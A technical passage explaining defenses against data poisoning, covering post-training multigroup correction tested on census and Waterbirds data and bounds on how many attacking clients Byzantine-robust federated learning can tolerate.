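Ordinary training can fail this test badly. Suppose a learner can only predict 0 for everyone or 1 for everyone, and half the population has each label. The labels in a random sample will be almost evenly split, so flipping a few can change the majority label and therefore the prediction for every group. Training a separate model for each group would prevent this, but it becomes impractical with many overlapping groups, and each model could not learn from data outside its group.

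Hu and colleagues instead correct a model after training:

1. Train any model on all the data.
2. Look for a group where the sum of the predictions differs from the sum of the labels by more than ε*n*.
3. Shift every prediction in that group by ε in the direction that reduces the difference, keeping predictions between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until no such group remains.

Each correction lowers the average squared error on the training data by at least ε², so the process ends after at most about 1/ε² steps. The process moves each group's average prediction close to the average label in that group's own data. For example, if 60% of a group's labels are positive and poisons elsewhere have pushed its average prediction down to 30%, the correction brings it back to about 60%.

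The tests used US census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Changing labels among White men biased ordinary models' predictions for White women and for Black men and women, although those groups' data was unchanged. A second attack added mislabelled records of White men chosen to resemble White women. The corrected models kept bias low in both tests and were about as accurate as before the correction.

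The guarantee is weaker for small groups because the formula averages over the whole population. An ε of 0.005 allows a shift of one percentage point in a group that makes up half the population, but 50 points in a group that makes up 1%. A smaller ε would tighten the guarantee, but the sample size that Hu and colleagues prove sufficient grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so reducing ε to a tenth would take about 10,000 times as many examples.

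A more basic problem for a task like Waterbirds is that the correction has to identify a group from the input alone, because the class of a new image is unknown. It could use the group "birds on land", but not "waterbirds on land". Only 56 of the 3,554 training images with a land background show waterbirds. If a model gave all 3,554 images a 1.6% chance of showing a waterbird, its average prediction would be correct, but it would still misclassify every waterbird on land.

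As Hu and colleagues point out, earlier work on fairness with corrupted data, including that of Konstantinov and Lampert, doesn't consider where in the data the corruption is. The two results are consistent, because multigroup robustness protects a small group from changes to other people's data but not from an attack on its own. If an attacker flips 1% of all labels from negative to positive, and all of them are in a group that makes up 2% of the data, the multigroup bound allows that group's average prediction to move by 50 percentage points.

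### How many attackers can federated learning tolerate?

In federated learning, an attacker can imitate a client with rare data much as a poison can imitate a rare example. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove how the differences between honest clients limit what any method can achieve. If $g_i$ is the gradient of honest client *i* and $\bar g$ is the average over all *h* honest clients, they assume

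$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_i \lVert g_i - \bar g \rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2 \lVert \bar g \rVert^2$$

The constant *G* limits the differences that remain even at the best shared model, and *B* limits how fast the differences grow away from it. With *f* attackers among *n* clients, a method can guarantee a limited error only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

Even then, for some tasks the model's average loss on honest clients will exceed the lowest possible value by at least

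$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{f}{n-2f-B^2f}$$

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves. With 20 clients and *B*² = 2, the attackers must make up less than a quarter of the total, so the server can tolerate at most four. Going from two attackers to four raises the second factor from 1/6 to 1, so twice as many attackers make the unavoidable error six times as large. If *B* were 0, the same factor would rise only from 1/8 to 1/3, and the server could tolerate nine attackers.

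The proof again relies on two histories that produce the same data. The data from one set of *f* clients favour moving the model to a distant point, the data from another set of *f* clients favour keeping it at zero, and the data from the remaining clients barely favour either. Either of the first two sets could be the attackers, and the server can't tell which.

The bound has a simple meaning for rare data in an idealised case. Suppose *k* of the *h* honest clients hold the only data relevant to some parameter and all send the same gradient for it, while the others send zero. Then *B*² has to be *h*/*k* − 1, and the condition on *f*/*n* reduces to

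$$f < k$$

so there must be fewer attackers than clients with the rare data. If two of 18 honest hospitals treat a rare disease, *B*² is 8 and attackers must make up less than 10% of all clients. One attacker among 19 is below that limit, but two among 20 reach it exactly. If only one hospital treats the disease, a single attacker is enough to remove any guarantee.

Real clients usually share more than clients in the idealised case. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding only one digit, and attackers who reversed the sign of their updates. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all failed once attackers were more than a quarter of the clients, even with an extra step that mixes each update with its nearest neighbours. Earlier theory had put this limit at one half, while the idealised case with one client per digit would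 put it at one eleventh.

Allouah and colleagues (2024) study training in which the server samples only some of the clients in each round. Their upper bound on the error has a term that doesn't shrink with more rounds. That term includes the differences between honest clients, multiplied by the share of malicious clients that the server must tolerate in a round. In the earlier example, 10% of clients were malicious but the server had to tolerate 12 in every 30, so the multiplier is 0.4 instead of 0.1. Extra local training steps can reduce the error from random noise, but not the error from clients having different data.

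These federated bounds limit the average loss over honest clients but set no separate limit for the worst-served client. If the honest clients are 18 hospitals, an average excess loss of 0.05 could come from a small excess at every hospital, or from an excess of 0.9 at the only hospital that treats a rare disease and none at the others.
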